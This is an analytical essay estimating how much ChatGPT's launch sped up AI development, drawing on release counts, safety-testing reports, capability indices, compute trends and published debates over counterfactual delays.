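The total quadrupled in 2023, but OpenAI released two main models that year, as it had in 2022. All of the increase came from Anthropic and Google, which had previously kept their models internal or shown them to small groups. This is consistent with the launch persuading companies to make their models public. OpenAI's release rate did not jump until 2025, when it had several close competitors and new training methods, so ChatGPT's launch is a much weaker explanation for that rise.

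Releases also differ in how much progress they represent. GPT-4 came almost three years after GPT-3 and was a very large improvement, while GPT-5.2 came about a month after GPT-5.1. Bard's first model was a small version of a model Google had announced in 2021, so its release added to the 2023 count without advancing what Google could do.

Suppose a laboratory improves its models at a steady rate. If it releases its best model once a year, the newest public version is on average six months behind the one inside the company. With six releases a year, evenly spaced, the average falls to one month. In general, with T months between releases, the average lag is T/2:

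average lag = T / 2

Moving from one release a year to six would therefore give the public models that are five months newer on average, even if the laboratory's research had not sped up. Someone who judged progress only from public products would see a burst of improvement during the change. More frequent releases can speed up research through users' feedback and revenue, but they can also take researchers' time away from the next large model. We cannot tell which of these happened from the number of releases alone.

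### Whether safety testing shrank

Critics of the AI race argue that ChatGPT made the industry less careful. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, called the competition "a race to the bottom" in an article the institute excerpted. According to the article, ChatGPT's release had probably pushed other companies to deploy their own models, such as Bard.

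OpenAI's later record offers some support. Testers had six months to evaluate GPT-4 but only days to evaluate o3, according to a Financial Times report summarized in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) noted that the newspaper's sources, eight people familiar with the matter, also described less thorough tests and fewer resources. The lost time could matter, since Windows Central reported that one person told the newspaper testers had discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into their work. The same article cited a 2024 report that OpenAI had sent invitations to a GPT-4o launch party before its safety team had run the tests.

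But GPT-4 is a counterexample to any immediate cut in testing. OpenAI released it during the most intense months of the rush, yet tested it for longer than ChatGPT. More than 50 outside experts had tried to make it produce dangerous or harmful answers. OpenAI (2025) also reported "extensive safety evaluations" before releasing GPT-4.5, but this carries less weight than the account of GPT-4's testing because it is the company's own description and includes no measure of the time spent.

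Testing also spread to more organizations. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and in late 2024 it and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Between September 2023 and May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published rules that made further development or release depend on tests for dangerous abilities. No government ran such tests in 2022. Much of the political interest in testing came from the public's discovery of chatbots, so ChatGPT's launch may have led to some tests as well as shortening others.

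A model can go through more kinds of tests in less time, and neither the number of kinds nor the time spent establishes whether bad results would stop a release. The evidence of a cut in testing directly after the launch is strong only for Google, where executives accepted risks with Bard that they had refused to take with earlier chatbots. At OpenAI, the reported cuts came in 2024 and 2025, and the Financial Times' sources attributed them to competition from Meta, Google and xAI. That competition would probably have developed even if the first popular chatbot had arrived a few months later.

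By December 2025, OpenAI was also under pressure from Google. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman issued a "code red" that month after Google's Gemini 3 gained ground on ChatGPT. He promised a new reasoning model for the following week.

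## Measured capabilities and training compute before and after the launch

More money, staff and releases do not by themselves mean that AI improved faster, but two measures of ability cover enough years to check. Progress on both sped up in 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's launch and around the time of the first *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem in many written steps before answering. Neither measure shows a clear change of pace in late 2022, but there are so few data from before the launch that researchers could easily have missed one.

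### How researchers compare models from different years

A single benchmark (a standard set of test questions) is useful for only a few years. Early models score near zero on it, and before long the best ones get almost everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore joins many benchmarks into one scale. In the underlying method, which comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), every model has an ability, C, and every benchmark has a difficulty, D:

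expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

The slope, a, measures how sharply a benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores at once. This method can compare GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 even if they share no benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on.

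Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the index combines 37 benchmarks. Epoch AI fixes the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025).

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a *time horizon* instead. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and has each model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human time. The time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon means that a model completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

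The table gives both measures for some leading models, along with their estimated training compute in arithmetic operations. All the figures come from Epoch AI, which took the time horizons from METR. The time horizon for GPT-3.5 is for a later version of that model.

| Model | Release | ECI score | Time horizon | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | | 9 seconds | 3.1 × 10²³ |
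| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 119 | 36 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 5 minutes | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 127 | 6 minutes | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | 19 minutes | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142 | 39 minutes | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139 | 27 minutes | 4.0 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 6.6 × 10²⁵ |
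| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 | 4 hours 49 minutes | |

Both measures have risen a good deal since then. Claude Fable 5 set an ECI record of 162 in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR put the time horizon of another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, which is near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure.

### How much progress sped up, and when

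Epoch AI first looked for a change of pace in data up to December 2025. It scored 149 models and kept the 17 that scored higher than every earlier model. It then fitted two straight lines joined at a break, tried 5,000 dates for the break, and chose the one with the smallest errors, 8 April 2024. Before that date, the top score rose by 8.3 points a year, and afterward it rose by 15.5 points a year. The METR data showed a 40% speed-up in October 2024.

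The April date is imprecise. In repeated calculations on new samples drawn from the same data, 90% of the estimated break dates fell between 17 March 2023 and 19 August 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) describes a more demanding test. The researchers compared eight types of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a fixed date. They fitted each curve to the earlier data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the process. This compares the curves more fairly than fitting them to the whole record would, because a flexible curve can fit almost any past data.

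Progress accelerated on three of the four measures tested: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, gave the best predictions for these three. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves predicted the results nearly as well, so the precise shape of the acceleration remains uncertain.

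The exception was WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted its data best. Only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. But the other three measures lean heavily on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answers, so the result may also mean that abilities that are harder to check did not speed up as much.

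Epoch AI later repeated the comparison with ECI scores from 1 September 2026. Reasoning models had advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. The trend line for reasoning models also starts almost five points above the other, or about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

The break dates differ mainly because of the methods. A fit made of two joined lines cannot show a sudden jump, so if reasoning models brought a sudden gain in late 2024, the best fit bends some months earlier. That probably explains why the first analysis put the break in April, before any reasoning model was public. The latest analysis sorted the models by type instead of searching for a date, and its line for reasoning models begins with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. The earlier rate is 8 points in one analysis and 6 in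 the other because the first includes the gains of 2022 and the step up to GPT-4, while the second starts from GPT-4.

April 2024 is 16 months after ChatGPT's launch, and September 2024 is 21 months after it.

### Four records from before the launch

The ECI can barely be used to test for a break in the trend in November 2022, because only four of the 17 record-setting models came out before ChatGPT. These were Gopher and GLaM in December 2021, Megatron-Turing NLG in January 2022 and GPT-3.5 in March. They span little more than three months, which is too short to establish an earlier trend for comparison.

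Their scores are also very uncertain. The confidence interval for Megatron-Turing NLG runs from 94 to 127, which equals about four years of progress at 8 points a year. Epoch AI warns readers to be careful with any score from before 2023, and it leaves such models out of its regular index.

METR's series goes back further, to GPT-2 in 2019, so it is somewhat better suited to the question. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the time horizon doubled about every six and a half months. Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which covers most of the first year and a half after ChatGPT, it doubled about every eight months. It then doubled about every four months up to Claude Opus 4.5. These rates are rough, because each depends on just two models and the uncertainty interval for Opus 4.5 runs from under two hours to about 20. Still, they show no sign of a faster pace in 2023. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under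 Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) treats the growth from 2019 to 2025 as constant.

GPT-4 was released during the rush that followed ChatGPT's launch, but according to its system card, its main training, the source of most of its capabilities, ended in August 2022. This is consistent with OpenAI's announcement, which mentions six months of work on the model's behaviour before release. Nearly all of GPT-4's advance therefore came before the launch, so using its release date to compare progress before and after the launch can be misleading.

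The highest score among public models barely rose in the year after GPT-4, even though it was the busiest year of product launches. In the September 2026 scores, GPT-4 has 126.2 points and Claude 3 Opus, the next model to beat it, has 126.5. This pause does not prove that the rush to launch products slowed research, since almost three years had passed between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

Meanwhile, the other laboratories were catching up. Google went from 115 points with PaLM 2 in May 2023 to 127 with Gemini 1.5 Pro a year later, and by July 2024 Meta and Mistral had also passed GPT-4. ChatGPT's launch may well have sped up their progress. A trend fitted only to record-setting models leaves out this progress, which mattered later because OpenAI then had several rivals close behind it.

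### Training compute kept to its old course

If the money had gone straight into larger training runs, training compute should have started to grow faster some time after 2022. Epoch AI surveyed models from 2010 to May 2024 and found that the training compute of the largest models had grown by a factor of four to five each year. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI gives the same rate for leading language models but warns that little is known about closed models after early 2025.

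The estimates for individual models fit this rate or fall below it. Training compute grew by a factor of about 4.5 a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4. It grew by about 3.9 a year from GPT-4 to xAI's Grok 4, which used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025, and by only 1.6 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The GPT-4 figure could be off by a factor of two or more in either direction, so the difference between 4.5 and 3.9 means little, but the estimates show no acceleration after GPT-4.

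In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the pretraining loss of 13 models, tested on the company's own program code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unfamiliar text after its first stage of training, before any reinforcement learning. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). That drop also predates ChatGPT's launch.

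The loss then almost stopped falling. Cotra and Denain estimate a decline of 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). At that rate, the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would have taken more than three and a half years. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure, and concluded that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from work done after pretraining. He also mentioned a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens, which would distort comparisons with GPT-4.

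From February 2026 the loss fell about seven times faster. New data centres may have contributed to this acceleration, but it began more than three years after ChatGPT's launch. By then the laboratories had many other reasons to spend and AI systems helping with the research.

### Could the money of 2023 have arrived in 2024?

ChatGPT's launch could have caused the break even though it came 16 to 21 months later. Chips took time to arrive and new researchers took time to become useful, so models released in 2024 are about the first that the rush could have improved.

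OpenAI's computing capacity grew on roughly that schedule. Epoch AI estimates from the company's electrical power figures that it had the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, almost 40 times its expected 2022 spending on computing and data. This growth, like the company's hiring, depended on having a popular product.

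However, the first reasoning models needed little of this capacity for their final training. The reasoning stage of o1 probably took less than 10% as much compute as the pretraining of GPT-4o, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. If Epoch's estimate of GPT-4o's compute is about right, o1's reasoning stage would have taken less than a fifth of the compute OpenAI had already used for GPT-4 in 2022.

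DeepSeek's models are even clearer evidence that a shortage of chips wasn't the main thing holding reasoning models back. The company built R1 by giving its existing V3 model further training, which took an estimated 6 × 10²³ operations, about 3% of GPT-4's total. The ECI score rose from 133 to 140, more than a year's progress at the earlier pace. However, DeepSeek already knew from o1 that the approach worked, and these figures omit the failed experiments that precede a successful run.

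The ideas behind reasoning models also predate ChatGPT's launch. Google researchers reported in January 2022 that large models solve more problems when they write out the intermediate steps. Two months later, a team from Stanford and Google described a way to train a model on its own successful reasoning. OpenAI would probably have pursued this work without ChatGPT, but with fewer people and less room for trial and error, so its first reasoning model might have come some months later.

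ChatGPT's launch may have had little to do with the start of the faster trend, but the spending that followed the launch probably did much to sustain it through 2025 and 2026. Epoch AI found that compute for reasoning training grew about tenfold every three to five months, and at that rate a cheap technique soon becomes expensive.

The launch could have had a large effect on training compute even though the growth trend did not change. Growth of four to five times a year becomes more expensive every year, even as chips improve, and the laboratories might have been unable to sustain it without the investment that followed the launch. Ruling this out would require knowing how much investors and cloud companies would have paid for the generation after GPT-4 on the strength of GPT-4 alone.

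### What algorithmic progress leaves for investment

Large training runs seem to explain only part of recent progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, credits algorithmic progress with most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

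That limit is less than five times GPT-4's estimated compute. On the old trend, the largest models would have passed it in 2024 and reached about 3 × 10²⁷ by the middle of 2026. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a LessWrong thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), that "most" allows exceptions. Anthropic's largest models may therefore have exceeded the limit.

Kaplan also compared pretraining loss with scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, and *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. Most of the difference among these four models comes from reinforcement learning rather than a better base model.

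A rough calculation can put a number on the algorithms' share. Models need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same ability, according to Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. If compute also grows 4.5 times a year, the two multiply, and the algorithms' share of the total is

ln 6 / (ln 6 + ln 4.5) ≈ 54%

If compute rose only from GPT-4's level to 10²⁶ over three years, a factor of about 1.7 a year, algorithms' share is nearly 80%. Kaplan wrote that outside estimates of Anthropic's training compute have usually been too high. If so, Epoch's sixfold figure may be too low, and algorithms' share would be even higher.

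The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* in 2025. It cites an older estimate of threefold algorithmic gains a year for 2012 to 2023, and its own analysis gives 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025. These estimates can't be compared to find the launch's effect, because the older one covers only pretraining and the newer one also includes everything done afterward. The newer one also measures how little compute later models need to match an ability that an earlier model has already reached. A reader commented on the LessWrong version that a few models with unusually wasteful training, such as Grok 3, produce most of the newer result.

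Investment also contributes to the share of progress credited to better algorithms, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, which require chips and salaries. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The extra money could therefore have sped up progress considerably without any single training run becoming much larger.

The effect of higher spending on AI progress depends on what the laboratories bought with it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. Much of the rest ran recommendation systems, other companies' models and services for customers. OpenAI also used part of its own capacity to answer users' questions, so doubling the industry's spending need not have doubled the experiments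 that led to better models.

Whitfill and his co-authors base their forecasts on a model in which spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress, and the time horizon grows in proportion to compute. If they are right, AI in a world that spent less on compute after 2022 would have fallen behind ours, even though better algorithms accounted for most of the visible progress.

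## Models and numerical estimates of the delay

How much slower AI development would have been without ChatGPT depends partly on how soon another popular chatbot would have appeared. For a century, sociologists have asked much the same question about inventions, namely how soon someone else would have made them if the inventor had not been there.

### Inventions that several people made at once

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both worked out calculus, Darwin and Wallace both thought of natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both designed a telephone. Ogburn and Thomas argued that once the necessary knowledge and tools exist, an invention no longer depends on any one person.

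Robert Merton went further in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). He argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern, and that many discoveries credited to one person would also have been made by others if rivals had not stopped working on them when they saw someone else publish. In his view even a genius can be replaced, though it may take many people. He found 32 discoveries by the physicist Lord Kelvin that others also made.

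But a replacement can take a long time to appear. Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber studied 264 multiple discoveries in detail. In about a fifth of the cases, the separate discoveries came within a year of each other, and in about a third they were spread over ten years or more. Such lists also leave out discoveries that nobody else would have made for a long time, because those look like the work of one person.

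The training method behind ChatGPT fits Merton's pattern well. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all described versions of it between March and September 2022. The three teams weren't fully independent, since Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Still, a well-behaved assistant probably wouldn't have taken many years to appear once large language models existed.

The launch is a different matter. Gray designed a telephone at about the same time as Bell, but he thought it had little commercial value and went back to improving the telegraph. Several companies were in a similar position in November 2022. They had chatbots but doubted that the public wanted them, or feared what would happen if it did. Better research could not have settled that doubt, because a company learns whether people want a product mainly by offering it to them. Once one company has done so, the others learn the answer without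 launching a product of their own.

Simultaneous invention is therefore good evidence that someone else would have built a chatbot like ChatGPT, but weaker evidence that someone would have released one soon. *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, a post for people worried about AI risk, uses the term "dangerous argument" for the claim that advancing AI matters little if others will do similar work shortly afterward. The strength of that claim depends largely on how long the others would take.

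### A simple model of the wait

Suppose each company launches chatbots at random, at an average rate of h per month, and each launch has a chance p of becoming a hit. If the companies act independently, hits arrive at a rate equal to p times the sum of the companies' rates, and the average wait for the first one is

mean wait = 1 / (p × sum of h)

For illustration, suppose OpenAI averages 0.25 launches per month and all other companies together average the same. If p is 0.3, the mean wait is 1 / (0.3 × 0.5), or 6.7 months. Without OpenAI, it is 1 / (0.3 × 0.25), or 13.3 months. Removing OpenAI doubles the wait because it makes half of the launches in this example.

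The answer is very sensitive to p:

| Chance that a launch is a hit (p) | Mean wait with OpenAI | Mean wait without OpenAI | Chance of no hit in the first year without OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 months | 40 months | 74% |
| 0.3 | 6.7 months | 13.3 months | 41% |
| 0.75 | 2.7 months | 5.3 months | 11% |

The bottom row applies to free, general assistants open to everyone, which have perhaps a 70% to 80% chance of success. The top row applies to waiting-list demos and chatbots limited to a few fixed activities. A value of 0.3 is a reasonable average if companies would have released a mixture of the two.

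Waits in this model also vary widely around the mean. The distribution has a long tail, so the median is only about 70% of the mean. With p at 0.3 and no OpenAI, the median wait is nine months, but about one wait in six lasts more than two years.

### Where the companies were not independent

The companies watched each other closely, so the assumption of independence fails in several ways, some of which make the estimated delay too long and others too short.

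Anthropic was waiting for someone else to go first, so its rate before the first hit was close to zero and adds almost nothing to the sum. OpenAI hurried when it heard about a rival, so its rate depended on what others seemed to be doing. Microsoft needed OpenAI's models for Bing, so if OpenAI had not existed, rather than just not launching ChatGPT, Microsoft's rate would have been zero too. If Microsoft accounts for 0.1 of the other companies' combined rate of 0.25, removing it raises the mean wait from 13.3 months to about 22.

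Failures can also make companies more cautious, as Galactica's did at Meta, but in the simple model a failed launch has no effect on the next one.

Uncertainty about p lengthens the expected wait. The public may have been ready for a chatbot, so that most launches would have worked, or so unready that nearly all would have failed. If p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, its average is still 0.3. But without OpenAI the mean wait is 40 months if p is 0.1 and 8 months if it is 0.5, which averages to 24 months, compared with 13.3 if p is known to be 0.3.

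Improving models, by contrast, shorten the expected delay. Each new generation was cheaper to run and less likely to embarrass its owner, so both the launch rates and the chance that a launch would be a hit were probably rising. Suppose the rate of hits without OpenAI starts at 0.075 a month, as in the example, and rises steadily so that it has doubled after seven and a half months. The mean wait then falls from 13.3 months to about 7.5.

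A company with a plan also does not launch at random. At a constant rate of 0.25 a month, OpenAI would have a 5% chance of still having released nothing after a year, which is hard to reconcile with its plan to release chatbots alongside GPT-4 in early 2023. When only OpenAI's timing changes, company records are therefore a better guide than the formula, and they suggest a delay of three to four months. The formula is more useful for the rival-first scenario, in which nobody had a firm date. Its result of 13.3 months is close to the central estimate of about a year for Google, but this does not confirm the estimate, because the formula's rates are only illustrative.

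### From a late chatbot to late capabilities

A second formula turns the launch delay, D, into the capability delay, d. Suppose AI improves at a pace of g0 until the boom starts and at a faster pace of g1 afterward. If the boom starts D later, the laboratories spend that time working at the old pace instead of the new one and fall (g1 − g0) × D behind. They then advance at g1, so they reach every later level of capability late by

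d = D × (g1 − g0) / g1 = D × (1 − g0/g1)

For a launch delay of 3.5 months and a boom that made progress 10% faster, the resulting delay d is 3.5 × (1 − 1/1.1) months, or about 10 days. If the boom instead raised the pace from 8 to 15 points a year, roughly as growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index sped up in 2024, d is 3.5 × (1 − 8/15), or 1.6 months.

| Launch delay (D) | Boom makes progress 10% faster | 25% faster | From 8 to 15 points a year |
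|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 0.3 months | 0.7 months | 1.6 months |
| 9 months | 0.8 months | 1.8 months | 4.2 months |
| 12 months | 1.1 months | 2.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 24 months | 2.2 months | 4.8 months | 11.2 months |

The last column assumes that the boom caused all of the speed-up, which is unlikely because much of the speed-up came with reasoning models. If the boom caused a quarter of it, the pace without the boom would have been 13.25 points a year by then, and a launch delay of 3.5 months would have set progress back by about 12 days.

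The speed-up began at least 16 months after the launch, but this lag doesn't change the formula. If money takes 16 months to turn into better models, a launch 3.5 months later delays the faster pace by 3.5 months too. The lag does determine which models would have come late, since those finished before the extra money took effect would have arrived on time.

### Christiano and Habryka

The most careful published attempt to quantify the launch's effect is an argument in the comments under a January 2023 blog post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023). In the post, Christiano defended his work developing RLHF at OpenAI against critics who said it made AI more useful and so hastened dangerous systems. He had an obvious interest in the answer, though he had left OpenAI almost two years before ChatGPT came out.

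Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI research, and he attributed most of that to RLHF. His estimate covers the whole industry, not just Microsoft's investment in OpenAI.

Christiano disagreed about what would have happened without the launch. He thought ChatGPT had its effect because people badly underestimated language models, and that they would have realized this anyway, "probably at the GPT-4 release". He thought it made more sense to ask how many dollars of investment the launch had brought forward, and by how long. He also objected that if ChatGPT is credited with $10 billion of investment, then GPT-3, the Transformer, Microsoft's willingness to invest and a dozen other causes should be credited with similar sums, and the total would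 far exceed the actual investment.

That complaint is only partly right. Another commenter gave the example of two founders who would each have failed without the other. The company would not have succeeded without either founder, so their separate effects add up to twice its value. Independent causes can also be larger than they first seem. If many unrelated events make investment vary by $100 billion (one standard deviation), a hundred events worth $10 billion each would produce that variation, because the squares of their effects add up. So $10 billion for ChatGPT was not obviously absurd, but it can't be added to similar figures for other events as if they were shares of a fixed total.

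Habryka then explained his figure. He guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, and that new products accounted for $50 billion to $125 billion of the variation between years. For his figure to hold, ChatGPT, as the most successful product, needed to account for only 8% to 20% of that variation. Christiano replied that he had not realized how broadly Habryka defined investment, and that he could accept an increase of 2% to 5%.

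He thought an increase of that size would bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. As a rough check, if research sped up in proportion to the money, 2% to 5% more for a year would save 7 to 18 days. Progress usually increases less than proportionally with money, so less than a week is reasonable. His overall estimate of the delay from not releasing ChatGPT at all was higher, at one to four weeks.

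Habryka's own estimate was 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the money ChatGPT attracted would go more directly into building AGI than most AI investment, and so would count three to five times as much. He also allowed for a small chance that the launch had hugely affected the race between companies.

The delay formula shows what each of them had to believe. A launch delay of 3.5 months is about 15 weeks. For d to be between one and four weeks, the boom must have made progress between 7% and 36% faster. For d to be eight weeks, it must have more than doubled the pace, and 16 weeks is longer than the launch delay. Habryka's range of eight to 16 weeks is much easier to defend if the next hit was a year away, because the boom would need to have made progress only 18% to 44% faster. He doubted that another company would soon have trained a chatbot in the same way, so part of the disagreement was probably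 about D, although the two men argued mostly about money.

Both wrote before the boom in data centre construction. By the end of 2025, Amazon, Google and Microsoft had spent a total of about $128 billion more on capital expenditure than the 2019 to 2022 trend implied. $10 billion now looks very small as a measure of that boom, but less so as a measure of ChatGPT's own effect in 2023, when the three companies spent less than the trend. Habryka raised his estimate by half after reading that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023, a figure that was probably too high.

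Christiano also argued that slowing AI now leads to faster progress later. If people keep underestimating the technology, spending starts later and lower, then grows faster once they notice. The delay formula omits this effect because it assumes the same pace after a late start as after an early one. In the 1.6-month example, the late world is about two points behind. If it then improved by 16 points a year instead of 15, it would catch up in two years. Nobody has measured how strong this effect would be, but it is a reason to think that the delays calculated with the formula would shrink over time.

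### Campos and Karnofsky

A longer estimate comes from Siméon Campos, who founded the AI safety organization SaferAI. In mid-2023 he guessed that Anthropic's existence had brought advanced AI forward by three to five months, mostly because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had probably both come out earlier as a result. His estimate therefore imagines a world without Anthropic, rather than one without the ChatGPT launch. He distrusted the argument that others would have done the same thing anyway, because he thought it assumed too much certainty about what would have happened. He also saw hardly any rivals near the frontier, and thought that without Anthropic, OpenAI could have waited longer before moving beyond ChatGPT and then beyond GPT-4.

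He was answering Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who had written about how AI companies could reduce risk. Karnofsky's main objection was that it is a big leap to assume that releasing a product some months earlier makes transformative AI (AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution) arrive the same number of months earlier. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later joined the company, so he was not a neutral judge of its effects, but this objection does not depend on his neutrality.

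Karnofsky held GPT-4's release date fixed, since press reports suggested that OpenAI had rushed out ChatGPT, which it would otherwise have bundled with GPT-4. Research would have continued between November and March. The most important companies were already well funded and could work at nearly full speed for those few months without a boom. GPT-4 would have been just as impressive when it arrived.

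The delay formula supports him. The delay d can equal D only if g0 is zero, which means the laboratories would have made no progress until the launch. In fact, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 before it released ChatGPT.

Karnofsky also described two ways investment might respond. Investment might be limited by the time it takes to raise funds, hire staff and build once people are excited about AI. A launch 104 days later would then delay the whole spending curve by 104 days, leaving spending about 14% lower at any given date. Or investment might depend on the best AI that people can see. In that case, GPT-4 would have brought investment to the same level in March 2023 whether or not ChatGPT had come first, and the lasting effect would be close to zero. Karnofsky guessed that the truth lay in between. A delay halfway between the two would leave spending about 7% lower.

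The spending data slightly favour the second view, because Google and Amazon did not spend much more until well after GPT-4 came out. But the timing of Nvidia's orders and Google's "code red" fits the first view just as well.

### Whether an early launch compounds

Campos replied that an early launch has compounding effects, because it brings in money and talent sooner, and better AI then helps to build the next generation. He therefore considered the months gained on a product a lower bound on the months gained on transformative AI. Karnofsky did not see how bringing several things forward by three months could bring the end point forward by more than three.

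An extension of the delay formula can test whether the delay changes if AI speeds up AI research. It assumes that the pace of progress depends on how capable AI already is, and that the boom multiplies this pace by a constant, g1/g0. Reaching a given level of capability then takes the same amount of work, measured in months of research at the boom's pace, whether the boom starts early or late. Each month before the boom completes only g0/g1 of a month's work, so a boom that starts D months late leaves the laboratories D × (1 − g0/g1) months behind. The original formula gives the same delay, however strongly AI speeds up AI research.

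Karnofsky was right that compounding widens the difference in capability between the two worlds on any given date but not the difference in time. The world that is behind also progresses faster each month once it reaches the same stage.

The result could fail in two ways. First, the late start might do lasting damage to the boom, for example if investors had lost patience in the meantime. If the pace after a 3.5-month delay were 14 points a year instead of 15, d would pass D after about two and a half years and keep growing. Second, the opportunity might close on a certain date. A laboratory that had to order its chips before an export ban or a financial crisis could lose years by being a few months late. Campos did not argue for either, but he did point to lasting effects of competition, such as an extra rival showing investors that catching up with OpenAI is possible.

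In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic can influence other companies' safety practices more if it leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He concedes the direction of the effect, but not its size.

### The guess of three to seven years

A much larger estimate that sometimes appears in the same debates comes from a LessWrong commenter, who guessed that OpenAI had "burned" three to seven years of the time left before AGI. The guess is about how much later someone would have developed technology like ChatGPT's if OpenAI had not scaled GPT-2 up into GPT-3 and invested in RLHF. It does not cover a scenario in which the technology exists and OpenAI leaves it unreleased for a few months. The commenter was not confident in the figure and asked others for better ones.

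The reasoning behind it is still useful. The commenter considered two scenarios. If AGI arrives when computing becomes cheap enough, an early chatbot gives people more warning but doesn't change the date. If AGI arrives when researchers have had enough new ideas, each idea that comes early brings it closer. The commenter thought the real world was nearer to the second scenario.

Algorithms seem to account for more than half of recent progress, which supports that view. But ChatGPT's launch contained few new ideas, since OpenAI had already published its training method. The launch could speed up the discovery of later ideas only by attracting researchers and funding for their experiments, which takes longer and achieves less than publishing a discovery.

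A three-year delay also seems long even for the bets on scaling. Google had Meena before GPT-3 came out and LaMDA a year after it. Another participant in the discussion thought Google and others were only about six months from releasing their own products. The two guesses don't conflict, because the first is about a world without OpenAI's research and the second is about a world where only its products are missing.

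### A six-week delay in 2026

Forecasters have recently modelled a real delay. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

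The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a mathematical model of how AI research speeds up as AI does more of it. Lifland (2026) used it in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* to estimate the effect of the six weeks. The median result was that dangerous capabilities would arrive two to three days later. Lifland thought this estimate was slightly too low.

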